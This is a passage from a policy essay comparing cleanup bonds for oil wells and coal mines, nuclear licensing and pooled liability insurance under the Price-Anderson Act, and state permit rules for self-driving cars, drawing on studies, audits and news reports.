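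Finally, people who each face a small part of a public danger have little reason to complain, as the example of two million scattered victims showed. The Romans partly solved this by letting any citizen object to building in a public place. The jurist Paul wrote that the state benefits when as many people as possible can protect its property. But the objector had to accept a bare promise from the builder, and Ulpian held that this promise did not entitle the builder to the praetor's protection. Ulpian thought nobody should build in a public place until it was clear what authority they had, so a builder on public land needed something closer to permission.

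Maritime law also relies partly on officials. The 1999 convention allows a ship to be arrested over a threat of damage to the environment or the coast, and a public body may be the claimant, so a government can demand security before any oil is spilled. Both conventions also leave governments and port authorities free to use their own powers to keep a ship from sailing, without bringing a claim.

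## Cleanup bonds for oil wells and coal mines

The best measurements of how a bond changes behavior come from oil wells. All operators of wells and mines must post cleanup bonds, usually alongside a permit. These bonds therefore provide evidence about the effect of pledging money, but not about whether neighbors or rivals would complain about the right companies.

### What an operator owes

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator has to plug it, because an open well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. On federal land the operator must also remove structures and replant the site, according to *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), a fact sheet by the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires coal companies to restore the land they mine and to post a bond before they get a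 permit. Cleanup earns nothing and comes after the site has stopped making money, so a company with too few assets to pay a court judgment may be better off walking away. Regulators call a well with no operator left to plug it an orphan well.

Operators can give security in several forms. A cash deposit is the safest for the government, but the operator cannot use the money until it has finished the cleanup. For a surety bond, the operator pays an annual premium instead. A self-bond is only the operator's promise, which regulators accept from companies that seem financially strong. Some states also run a pooled fund, which collects money from the whole industry and pays to clean up abandoned sites. The Texas fund has more than 20 sources of money, including bonds, according to TIPRO (2023), an association of independent producers in the state.

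The regulator releases the bond once the operator has finished the cleanup. If the operator abandons the site, the regulator can claim the money and hire a contractor, but it does not always do so. *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D* (2025), given by an economist testifying for New Mexico's independent producers, cited state records suggesting that the state had rarely pursued forfeitures. A surety can also fight the claim. In *Lawyers Surety Corp. v. State* (1988), the Court of Appeals of Texas reversed judgments for the full amount of two plugging bonds, and the state collected nothing from the surety.

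### The Texas mandate

By the late 1990s Texas had a growing number of orphan wells. The Texas House Committee on Environmental Regulation's *Interim Report 2002* (2002) gives three causes. An operator could put off plugging an inactive well forever by paying $100 a year. Companies sold declining wells to operators with lower and lower costs, and the last buyer might have no money for plugging. A few people bought old wells, sold the equipment and went out of business. Texas had begun requiring financial security in 1991, but an operator with no significant violations in the previous four years could pay a $100 fee instead of posting a bond.

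In 2001 the Texas legislature required every oil and gas operator to provide financial security. An operator could post $2 per foot of depth for each well, or a blanket bond for all its wells: $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for up to 100, and $250,000 for more. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in the state, began enforcing the rule in March 2002. It considered an annual premium below 12% of the bond reasonable, so a company with ten wells might pay up to $3,000 a year.

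Oil & Gas Journal's *TIPRO, TRC at odds over independents' bond requirements* reports that TIPRO supported requiring security from every operator, but wanted a three-year transition because it doubted that sureties could handle so much new business at once. The law allowed some alternatives until September 2004, including a nonrefundable annual fee of 12.5% of the bond.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the way Texas phased in the rule to measure its effects. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, and the commission had assigned the renewal months, so similar companies came under the rule at different times over twelve months. Boomhower compared exits before and after March 2002, and compared the output of companies already under the rule with that of companies not yet under it in the same month. The *Online Appendix for "Drilling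 Like There's No Tomorrow"* describes the data, which cover 10,489 producers, and checks the results against producers in Louisiana, where the Texas rule did not apply.

| Outcome | Smaller producers | Largest fifth of producers |
|---|---|---|
| Share leaving the industry in a year | Smallest fifth: 16.5% the year before, 28.3% in the year of the rule | 7.0% the year before, 7.1% in the year of the rule |
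| Orphan wells per lease among departing companies | Smallest four-fifths: 0.089 before, 0.029 after | 0.017 before, 0.010 after, a change too small to distinguish from chance |
| Violations of water protection rules | Smallest four-fifths: down 33% | No meaningful change |

The rule raised the exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points across companies of all sizes. The smallest four-fifths of producers also cut their output by about 5% once the rule applied to them. License renewals in the years before and after had no measurable effect on output, so renewal itself did not cause the cut.

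The fall in orphan wells is the most convincing environmental result. Departing companies had been leaving about 16 orphan wells a month, and this fell to about 3. The drop came when the rule began to affect departing companies, occurred mainly among small ones, and was about the same size when Boomhower used Louisiana for comparison. Boomhower put the damage from one orphan well at roughly $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater. At that figure, 13 fewer wells a month would prevent about $19 million in damage a year, though the estimate depends heavily on a survey of what Texas households would pay for clean water.

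The evidence on accidents and violations is weaker. After allowing for existing trends, Boomhower found that violations fell by about 23%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The drop began in June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, nine months before anyone had to comply. Companies may have improved their records early to get cheaper bonds, but something else could also have changed that summer. Boomhower looked for other new Texas oil and gas rules and found mostly procedural ones. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% with Louisiana as the comparison. The blowout figures are statewide totals, so they cannot show whether small companies caused the improvement.

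### The companies that left

The departures may have been a chilling effect or the purpose of the law, depending on which companies left and what happened to their wells. The companies with the worst environmental records left the market, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Most of their wells did not shut down. In the year of the rule, 15.6% of leases held by the smallest three-fifths of producers changed hands, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. For their best leases, the figures were 12.8% and 3.9%. Boomhower concluded that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. The rest was expensive to produce and may have cost society more than it was worth.

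*TAEP's Mills trying to bring stability to Texas independents* (Lawson, 2003) reports that Alex Mills, who led a Texas producers' group, complained that bonding and higher costs were pushing small operators out "because the risks now outweigh the rewards". But the risk of unplugged wells existed before the reform, when landowners and the state bore it. The law was right to target companies that could make money only if others bore that risk.

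Some careful companies probably left too. The smallest fifth of producers each had revenue below about $27,000 a year, so a $3,000 premium would take at least 11% of it. An owner with one 3,000-foot well could have posted a $6,000 bond instead, at a premium of up to $720, but an owner with several wells had no option that cheap. Boomhower acknowledged, in a passage Arscott quotes, that a surety's overhead can price out companies that would otherwise operate profitably.

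Texas had tried to spare careful companies by letting those with clean records pay a $1,000 fee instead of posting a bond if they could not get a bond at a reasonable price. But according to the House Research Organization's *Amending financial security requirements for oil and gas well operators* (2003), supporters of a 2003 bill to loosen the rules said bureaucratic obstacles had kept all but a handful of applicants from using this option. Opponents replied that the payments in the bill would not cover even a quarter of the cost of plugging one well.

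The lasting loss of companies was smaller than the jump in 2002 suggests. Over the next four years the exit rate stayed between 5% and 6%, lower than in any of the four years before the rule. Some of the companies that left in 2002 would probably have left soon anyway, although higher oil prices may also have kept the survivors in business. On balance, most of the departures seem to be ones the law was meant to cause, though it also seems to have had a chilling effect on some of the smallest operators.

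### Federal bonds and the cost of cleanup

A bond can only do this if it is large enough, and for decades most federal bonds were too small. The Bureau of Land Management leases federal land for drilling and holds bonds for the wells. *Oil and Gas* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, found that the bureau held an average of $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly less than in 2008. Cleaning up a well typically costs between $20,000 and $145,000. The bonds for 99.5% of wells were too small to cover the lower figure, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Reform Federal Oil and Gas Bonding*. By 2023 the bureau held about $425 million for 110,000 wells, or around 5% of the cleanup cost at its own estimated average of $71,000 per well.

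The minimum bonds dated from 1951 and 1960. In 2024 the Interior Department raised them and abolished nationwide bonds, which had let a company cover all its federal wells in the country for $150,000. The table compares the minimums with estimates by Taxpayers for Common Sense of the cost of cleaning up the wells under a typical bond.

| | Bond for one lease | Bond for all of an operator's wells in a state |
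|---|---|---|
| Old minimum, which the department proposed to restore in 2026 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Minimum since 2024 | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Cleanup cost for the median number of wells | $71,000 | $497,000 |
| Cleanup cost for the average number of wells | $994,000 | $4,686,000 |

The 2024 minimum for a statewide bond just covers the cost of cleaning up the median operator's wells, but only 11% of the average operator's cleanup cost, because some operators have a large number of wells.

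The main problem with blanket bonds is that the amount pledged per well falls as an operator adds wells. Under the old rule, an operator with 10 wells in a state posted $2,500 per well, while one with 100 posted $250. Arscott defends the discount by arguing that a large company would lose far more from a damaged reputation and refused permits than from a forfeited bond. That is true of a large company that is financially sound, but a blanket bond also lets a weak company take on more old wells without pledging any more money.

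Companies often sell such wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracks hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas. About 8% change operators in a typical year, according to NBER's summary of the paper, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had been transferred were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, and those that went to small companies were even less likely to have been plugged. Sales can be useful, since a small company with low costs may keep an old well running longer. A bond that grew with each well a company bought would allow those sales but make it harder to use them to avoid plugging.

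The federal increases may not last. In June 2026, the Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) proposed restoring the old minimums, and the bureau took comments until August 24. The 2024 minimums remain the law until a final rule replaces them. They already apply to new leases, but the bureau has moved to give operators with older statewide bonds another year, until June 2027, to increase those bonds (*Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds*).

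The bureau argues that high bonds tie up capital and reduce drilling, and that it can still demand more than the minimum from risky companies when it reviews their bonds. It had that power before 2024 too, yet 82% of bonds were at the minimum. The bureau says it has since improved its reviews with standard scoring and strict deadlines, and it now requires full coverage from operators with more than half their wells idle. These changes could help, but the earlier record gives good reason to expect the minimum to become the usual amount.

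### Self-bonds and failed sureties

Coal regulators have sometimes let mining companies self-bond, which leaves the regulator holding no outside money for cleanup. The Railroad Commission, which also oversees coal mines in Texas, let the mining and power company Luminant self-bond for cleanup that would cost $1.1 billion. Luminant's parent, Energy Future Holdings, then went bankrupt. According to the Texas Observer's *Mine Games*, the commission got Luminant to post that amount in collateral as part of the bankruptcy deal. Two years later, the commission was still letting four other coal companies self-bond. Three of the largest American coal producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, also entered bankruptcy with self-bonds outstanding in 2015 and 2016.

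Self-bonding saves a sound company the cost of a premium, and while the company stays sound it has enough at stake to do the cleanup. But the public needs the bond only if the company fails, and by then the company's promise may be worth very little. A regulator who notices the company weakening can demand a real bond, but that may push the company into bankruptcy. Texas was lucky that Luminant's owners and creditors wanted to keep the business going, which gave the commission something to bargain with. A company shutting its last mine has much less reason to agree.

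A surety can fail too. In 2001, New York's insurance regulator took control of Frontier Insurance, which had guaranteed many coal mines in Appalachia. Under federal rules, a mine whose surety becomes insolvent has at most 90 days to replace the bond before it must stop extracting coal. A careful mining company can therefore lose its business because its surety guaranteed too many companies that took poor care of their mines.

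The danger is greatest when a surety has guaranteed many companies in one industry, because a fall in prices can ruin them together. In one year of the pandemic slump, 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas and left many abandoned wells, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. Sureties can protect themselves by demanding collateral or keeping the right to cancel. Emerick (2025), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick*, told New Mexico regulators that the surety industry was reluctant to write bonds it could not cancel. But if a surety can cancel when a company gets into trouble, the bond may end shortly before the public needs it.

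### Small operators and larger bonds

Producers' groups argue that higher bonds would drive small operators out of business. In Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule* (2025), the owner of a small Wyoming company said the federal increases would leave it less cash for operations, including plugging. Arscott estimated that tying up money in a cash bond can cost an operator 10% or more of the amount each year. At 10%, a $150,000 bond costs $15,000 a year, about as much as running a simple gas well in New Mexico. The operator must also pay for plugging before it gets the deposit back.

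Arscott was testifying against a New Mexico proposal that would have required $150,000 for each inactive or barely productive well. If such wells made up more than 15% of a company's total, it would have had to post $150,000 for every well. In his example, a company with ten wells, one of them inactive, would post $400,000. If one more well became inactive or barely productive, the company would have to post $1.5 million. He expected companies to plug wells early to stay below the threshold, leaving usable oil in the ground. This is a good objection to a sudden threshold, but regulators could address it by raising the bond gradually.

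He also made a broader case for small bonds. Operators did about 95% of the plugging in New Mexico and the state did the rest, which he took as evidence that lawsuits and the loss of permits already keep most operators honest. But bonds are meant to cover the other 5%, and a company about to leave the industry has little reason to fear losing its permits.

The Texas study supports the producers on one point, since small companies did leave in large numbers. It gives less support to the claim that higher bonds would greatly reduce the country's oil production, because most of the production moved to other companies. But Texas required only $25,000 for ten wells. A rule of $150,000 per well would require 60 times as much, so Boomhower's results cannot show what such a bond would do. It could exclude many companies that would have plugged their wells.

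Wyoming has tried to protect small producers with a state-backed bonding pool, described in Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026). With a pool, a company doesn't have to fund its whole bond alone. But if every company pays the same fee, careful companies subsidize careless ones, and no company saves money by plugging a well. A pool keeps the incentive to plug wells only if it charges more to companies with many idle wells or bad records.

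### Sums that go stale

Lawmakers and agencies usually set a bond as a fixed sum, so inflation reduces its value every year. McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, written during a review of the Railroad Commission, noted that the amounts in Texas had last changed in 1991. The 2001 mandate made more companies post bonds but did not keep the amounts in line with costs. Texas had about 8,500 orphan wells when its legislature restricted further delays in plugging old wells, according to the Permian Basin Petroleum Association's *Texas bill sets 15 year limit for inactive oil and gas wells*.

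Costs can also rise much faster than inflation. The average cost to New Mexico of plugging an orphan well rose from $30,000 in fiscal 2019 to $163,000 in fiscal 2024. Arscott thinks part of the increase came from plugging the worst wells first and from slower approvals. Even so, a bond that covered the full average cost in 2019 would have covered less than a fifth of it in 2024.

Raising bond amounts is politically hard because operators stand to lose much more than any one taxpayer stands to gain. The New Mexico State Land Office raised its minimum bond to $150,000 in September 2026, the first increase in 40 years, according to KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026). Industry groups had argued that the office lacked the authority. The office expected them to sue, so on the day the rule took effect it asked a judge to confirm its power. Some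 politicians who favor drilling also want larger bonds. Troy Shelley, a Republican legislator in Utah who supports small producers, told Utah Public Radio in *Lower oil and gas bonds on federal land could cost taxpayers billions* (2026) that $25,000 would not even get someone out to plug a well.

Tying the bond amount to inflation would solve part of the problem. The $10,000 federal minimum of 1960 would have reached about $109,000 by 2025, more than the average cost of cleaning up one well. But wells also became deeper, and the minimum did not depend on how many a lease contained. A better rule would require a new estimate of the cleanup cost every few years and whenever a well changes hands, and would adjust the bond automatically. A surety would know in advance that its exposure could grow, and might charge more or refuse to write the bond.

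## Licenses and pooled insurance for nuclear power

A bond can cover the full cost of plugging an oil well because that cost is fairly predictable, but a reactor accident can cost more than the reactor's owner is worth. The United States therefore requires both a discretionary license and a financial guarantee for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve a reactor before anyone builds it, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the operator buy insurance and promise to help pay for accidents at other companies' reactors.

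### What a developer must show

A developer can apply for a construction permit and later an operating license, or for a combined license that covers both. Either way, it has to identify the accidents the plant must withstand and show that the design would do so. Since March 2026 it can also choose a newer set of rules, Part 53, which relies more on estimates of how likely each chain of failures is and how much harm it would do. Campbell (2026) writes in *Navigating Nuclear* that applicants under Part 53 propose their own measures of risk. Their estimates have to cover outside hazards, unusual fuels and the effects of several reactors on one site.

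The NRC's staff review the application, the agency holds a mandatory hearing, and the commissioners vote. Opponents can also ask for a contested hearing. The requirements are public, but the license is still discretionary because the commissioners judge whether a plant is safe enough.

TerraPower, a company backed by Bill Gates, applied in March 2024 to build a new type of reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported in December 2025 that they had found no safety reason to refuse a construction permit (NRC 2025). The commissioners authorized one in March 2026, five months ahead of the original schedule (American Nuclear Society, *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*, 2026). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, got a permit for a small reactor after a 14-month review (NRC 2026), but the NRC had scheduled 42 months to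 review the first design from NuScale, a developer of small reactors.

The NRC charges applicants by the hour. Its past reviews of combined licenses averaged 89,261 staff hours and $5 million in contractors' fees, according to its *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025). At the hourly rate for 2024, the total comes to about $33 million. The longest review took four times as many hours as the shortest. Since October 2026 the agency has capped its charges. The table gives the highest caps from the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Developers of advanced reactors pay less because Congress gave them a lower hourly rate.

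| Application | Ordinary cap | Cap for advanced reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | $18.3 million | $10.0 million |
| Operating license | $21.7 million | $10.7 million |
| Combined license, with no earlier approvals | $30.1 million | $14.6 million |
| Certification of a reactor design, with no earlier approvals | $33.6 million | $17.0 million |

Developers spend far more on preparing an application. NuScale spent over $500 million and 2 million labor hours on its first design, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*. TerraPower's permit took five years of engineering and a million staff hours of preparation (Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026)). But a company would have to do some of this work even if it didn't need a license. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) says that most of the $800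 million people quoted as the cost of licensing another reactor would go toward developing the design and testing that it worked.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the NRC, Congress wanted to guarantee money for victims and encourage private companies to build reactors despite the risk of enormous claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the pooled insurance system works.

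The operator of each plant must first buy as much liability insurance as private companies will sell, currently $500 million per site. If an accident does more damage than that, the operators of all 95 large American reactors share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million. Operators owe this charge, called a retrospective premium, only after an accident. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount.

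The insurance and the shared premiums together provide up to $16.3 billion, which is also the limit on the industry's liability for one accident. Congress would have to approve any further compensation, and the Act does not specify a source of funding for it. In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

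The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to the largest payments so far, about $71 million in current dollars. No American accident has exhausted a site's private insurance, so operators have never had to pay the shared premium.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster would have exhausted the insurance pool. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the Japanese public exceeded $90 billion. Because three reactors released radiation, the service assumes that a similar American disaster would trigger three rounds of premiums.

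| Money available under American rules | Amount | Share of $90 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $0.5 billion | 0.6% |
| Insurance and one round of premiums | $16.3 billion | 18% |
| Insurance and three rounds of premiums | $47.8 billion | 53% |

Three rounds would cost about $498 million per reactor, so a company with ten reactors would owe almost $5 billion. It might also have to pay while its plants earned nothing, if American regulators shut down all reactors as Japan had by May 2012. The promise to pay is somewhat like a coal company's self-bond, although it does not depend on a single company staying solvent.

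Many of the new small reactors will not join the pool, because it covers only reactors of at least 100 megawatts. NuScale's reactors produce 77 megawatts each. A plant with six of them would need no more than $74 million of private insurance, and the federal government would pay for further damage up to a total of $560 million. The chemical company Dow plans to use four 80-megawatt reactors at its Long Mott plant in Texas, which also fall below the threshold. The NRC has been studying whether to require more coverage, but *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors* (Rispoli, 2026) warns that insurers have limited capacity for nuclear risks and that developers need to approach them early.

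### How operators police each other

The shared premium gives each operator a financial stake in how well its competitors run their plants. Suppose a badly run reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole fund. The expected loss to the owners of the other 94 reactors is then about $166,000 a year per reactor, or $15.6 million in total. Inspections that cost $1 million a year and halved the risk would reduce that total by $7.8 million, but the owner of a single reactor would not pay for them alone. Operators therefore have a reason to set up a joint inspector.

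U.S. nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other nuclear companies, visit plants about every two years and grade them confidentially. A poor grade can raise what a plant pays Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage to members' own plants. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides $500 million of liability coverage, also inspects plants.

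The best-known example of this pressure comes from Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticized its management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then told the owner's board that management had failed, and the top executives left. Peer pressure helped remove them, but only after the owner had lost permission to run the plant.

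Inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither the NRC nor INPO had caught the damage earlier.

It is hard to tell how much the shared premium contributes to any of this. When operators founded INPO, the premium was only $5 million per reactor, so they were probably more afraid that another accident would turn the public and the government against all of them. Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer in the following decades, but the NRC had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

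Trout, who proposes a similar mutual insurer for AI companies, argues that insurers are most useful against catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. A reactor accident fits that description well. The nuclear pool's weakness is that the operator at fault pays the same shared premium as every other operator, so its main financial reason to be careful is that it would lose its reactor in an accident.

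### Did licensing strangle the industry?

In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump blamed the NRC for the industry's decline. The government authorized 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two reactors authorized since then have entered commercial operation. Trump also suggested in the order that hourly fees rewarded slow reviews, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke argues that nuclear power is expensive to build largely because the government regulates it much more heavily than natural gas.

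The review fees are too small to explain the decline. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, and the average $33 million review would be about 0.1% of that. Safety rules can add much more by requiring extra equipment or forcing changes during construction, as happened at many plants after Three Mile Island. If a company has already borrowed $10 billion at 8% interest, a one-year delay costs it $800 million in interest, about 24 times as much as the review.

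This example also shows why the effects of regulation are hard to separate from those of interest rates. Delays became especially expensive in the early 1980s, when interest rates passed 15%. Demand for electricity had been growing more slowly since the oil crisis of 1973, and utilities were canceling reactors even before Three Mile Island. More recently, nuclear power has had to compete with cheap gas. By Pielke's figures, a gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt of capacity in 2023, compared with $15,700 at Vogtle. A gas plant can also start earning money within two or three years.

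Some developers have obtained approval but not built anything. The first project to use an NRC-approved small reactor design ended in 2023, partly because of missed deadlines and budget overruns, according to nuclear-news' *With federal funding windfall, X-energy advances small nuclear reactor* (2026). Dow received its construction permit for Long Mott in November 2026, and the Energy Department has promised $1 billion to X-energy, which designed the reactors. But Dow has not decided whether to build, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). The government is also offering up to $17.5 billion in loans to speed up ten large reactors of the type built at Vogtle, which the NRC has already licensed. One of the officials responsible told reporters that building the same design repeatedly is the way to cut costs (The Lion's *Trump admin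 loaning $17.5 billion to clear one of American nuclear energy’s*).

Licensing therefore seems to have made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but it is unlikely to have caused the decline alone. When it stopped a safe reactor, utilities often burned coal or gas instead, and the pollution killed people.

The two-step process is risky because a developer can spend billions on a plant before learning whether it may operate. A combined license settles most questions before construction, but TerraPower and Dow both chose the two-step process.

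### Faster licensing in 2025 and 2026

The executive order required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within 12. In June 2026 the agency left binding deadlines to a later rule, but it adopted the fee caps to encourage speed. If a review costs more than the cap, the applicant does not pay the difference unless it caused the overrun. A developer still cannot start building just because the agency is late.

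Contested hearings now have deadlines of 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on the case's complexity. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that earlier hearings often took years. Hearings will also begin while NRC staff are still reviewing the application. The rule covers proceedings announced from December 3, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

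Another new rule lets developers reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments. In July the NRC also proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules, including those on emergency planning and where plants may be built. It hopes to consider a final version around the end of the year or early 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

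Critics doubt that the agency can work this fast without missing dangers. The agency expected to lose about 121 full-time positions in its main safety and licensing work in fiscal 2026, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks." The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, was skeptical of the rule on reusing data. Opponents of the rule said military data might be secret and military projects may accept different risks from civilian ones.

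The executive order also directed the NRC to reduce its independent safety committee to the legal minimum and to reconsider the principle that operators should keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable. For some license renewals, the agency now uses a shorter environmental review in which the public cannot comment on a draft.

NRC Chairman Ho Nieh denies that the agency is rushing, and the agency says applicants must still meet every safety requirement. That partly answers the objection to reused data, but the agency needs enough experienced people to check whether they do. A deadline may also make officials reluctant to raise a new question late in a review. Nobody can yet judge the results, because none of the new reactors approved under the faster schedules is running.

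### Why the country needs both

Above the liability cap, operators are much like a judgment-proof firm, because they pay no more in damages for a worse accident. A licensing agency can insist on a design that limits the size of an accident. X-energy, for example, expects the fuel at Long Mott to justify an emergency planning zone of 400 meters instead of the usual 16 kilometers. Insurance that covers a small fraction of the possible damage would give the company little reason to prove that the fuel justifies the smaller zone, but the NRC can withhold the license until it does.

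Insurance can compensate victims if the NRC licenses a dangerous plant by mistake, but some courts protect the licensed operator from liability. In the areas covered by three federal appeals courts, operators have this protection if they follow federal safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026). A fourth appeals court allowed two sisters in Missouri to sue over radioactive material even if the companies had followed the rules, and in May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision. The fourth court's approach is better for safety because it gives operators a reason to take precautions that the NRC has failed to require, which will matter more if the agency loosens its radiation standards.

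## Self-driving cars in California, Arizona and Texas

California requires both a discretionary license and proof of funds before a company may put self-driving cars on public roads, much as the federal government does for nuclear reactors. Arizona has let companies test them without a permit since 2015. Texas also allowed them by default until 2026, when it began to require an authorization for commercial driverless vehicles. Some companies have operated under more than one of these regimes, so we can compare how they responded to each and who noticed when their cars were dangerous.

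### California's permits

California's legislature allowed testing of self-driving cars in 2012, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its first rules two years later, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a human driver in the car, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars for public use. It grants a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death, according to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a decision by staff of the California Public Utilities Commission. The permit is a discretionary license because it depends on the DMV's judgment about safety. A company must apply again before it expands into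 a new area.

A company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The California Code of Regulations lets it do so with insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance. If it chooses a bond for deployed cars, the surety pays when the company fails to pay a final court judgment after a crash, according to a California DMV order. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, reports that the rules adopted in 2026 still require one of these guarantees.

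Every manufacturer must provide this security, whether or not anyone has complained. The money goes to people who have won in court, so the rule resembles compulsory insurance more than a surety of the peace. If a company's car blocks a fire engine and nobody sues, the company loses nothing under the rule.

The $5 million sum also stays the same as the fleet grows, so it comes to $312,500 per car for a company with 16 cars and $5,000 per car for one with 1,000. Blanket bonds for oil wells have the same flaw. Few crashes cost more than $5 million, but one software error can affect every car in a fleet, so a company could face several large claims at once.

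Companies that want to charge passengers for driverless rides need further approval from the CPUC. They must submit a passenger safety plan that covers how they will deal with hostile people and help riders with disabilities. Anyone may protest within 20 days. The table shows how long the commission took, using dates from the CPUC's list of applications. Cruise was a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo belongs to Google's parent company.

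| Application | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, first paid driverless service | November 5, 2021 | June 2, 2022 | 209 |
| Waymo, first paid driverless service | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Waymo, Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| Waymo, San José and nearby areas | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
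| Waymo, more of northern and southern California, and a new vehicle | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

The last approval came 266 days after the DMV accepted the same expansion, though Waymo took 68 of those days to file. During that period, CPUC staff asked how Waymo would stop children from riding alone and protect riders during a major disruption.

San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee protested that Waymo would hurt the taxi trade, and the agency also feared that stalled cars would block its trolley tracks. Staff rejected the protests because protesters may not use this procedure to reargue policies the commission has already settled, and because the DMV is responsible for road safety. Limiting the grounds for protest is a simple way to stop rivals from using complaints to delay a competitor, without requiring counter-security. But here it also excluded a reasonable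 question about blocked tracks.

### Permission by default

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to support testing in August 2015. The order created an oversight committee but did not require companies to apply for anything. In March 2018 he added a rule for cars with nobody inside, and the Arizona Legislature later put much of it into a statute, *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*. A company that keeps a licensed driver in the car still needs no permit. A company without one must give the state a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement that its cars can obey traffic laws, reach a safe state if the system fails, and meet insurance requirements. If it does not file these, the state can order its cars off the road immediately.

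Texas law used to go further by treating the driving system itself as a licensed driver and forbidding state agencies and cities to add their own rules. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) replaced this with an authorization for companies that carry goods or passengers without a human driver. Applicants make written statements much like those Arizona requires, and the Texas DMV "shall approve" a complete application, so this is an objective license. The authorization is free and does not expire, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Companies need only the insurance that the law already requires for that kind of vehicle.

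Texas began enforcing the law on May 28, 2026 and opened a website for public complaints, according to the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The department is unlikely to act unless a car's driving has caused or could cause serious bodily injury. It must then give the company a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the company fails to certify a fix, the department issues a decision, but a request for review can delay the decision from taking effect for up to 20 days. The company can then demand a hearing, and it gets its authorization back automatically if the state does not hold one within 60 days.

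These steps protect companies from unfounded complaints, but they also prevent the department from immediately suspending a company for running a dangerous car, though it can do so when a company fails to update its paperwork. The police can still enforce traffic laws in the meantime, but the company risks losing money only through fines and ordinary liability.

### Uber leaves San Francisco

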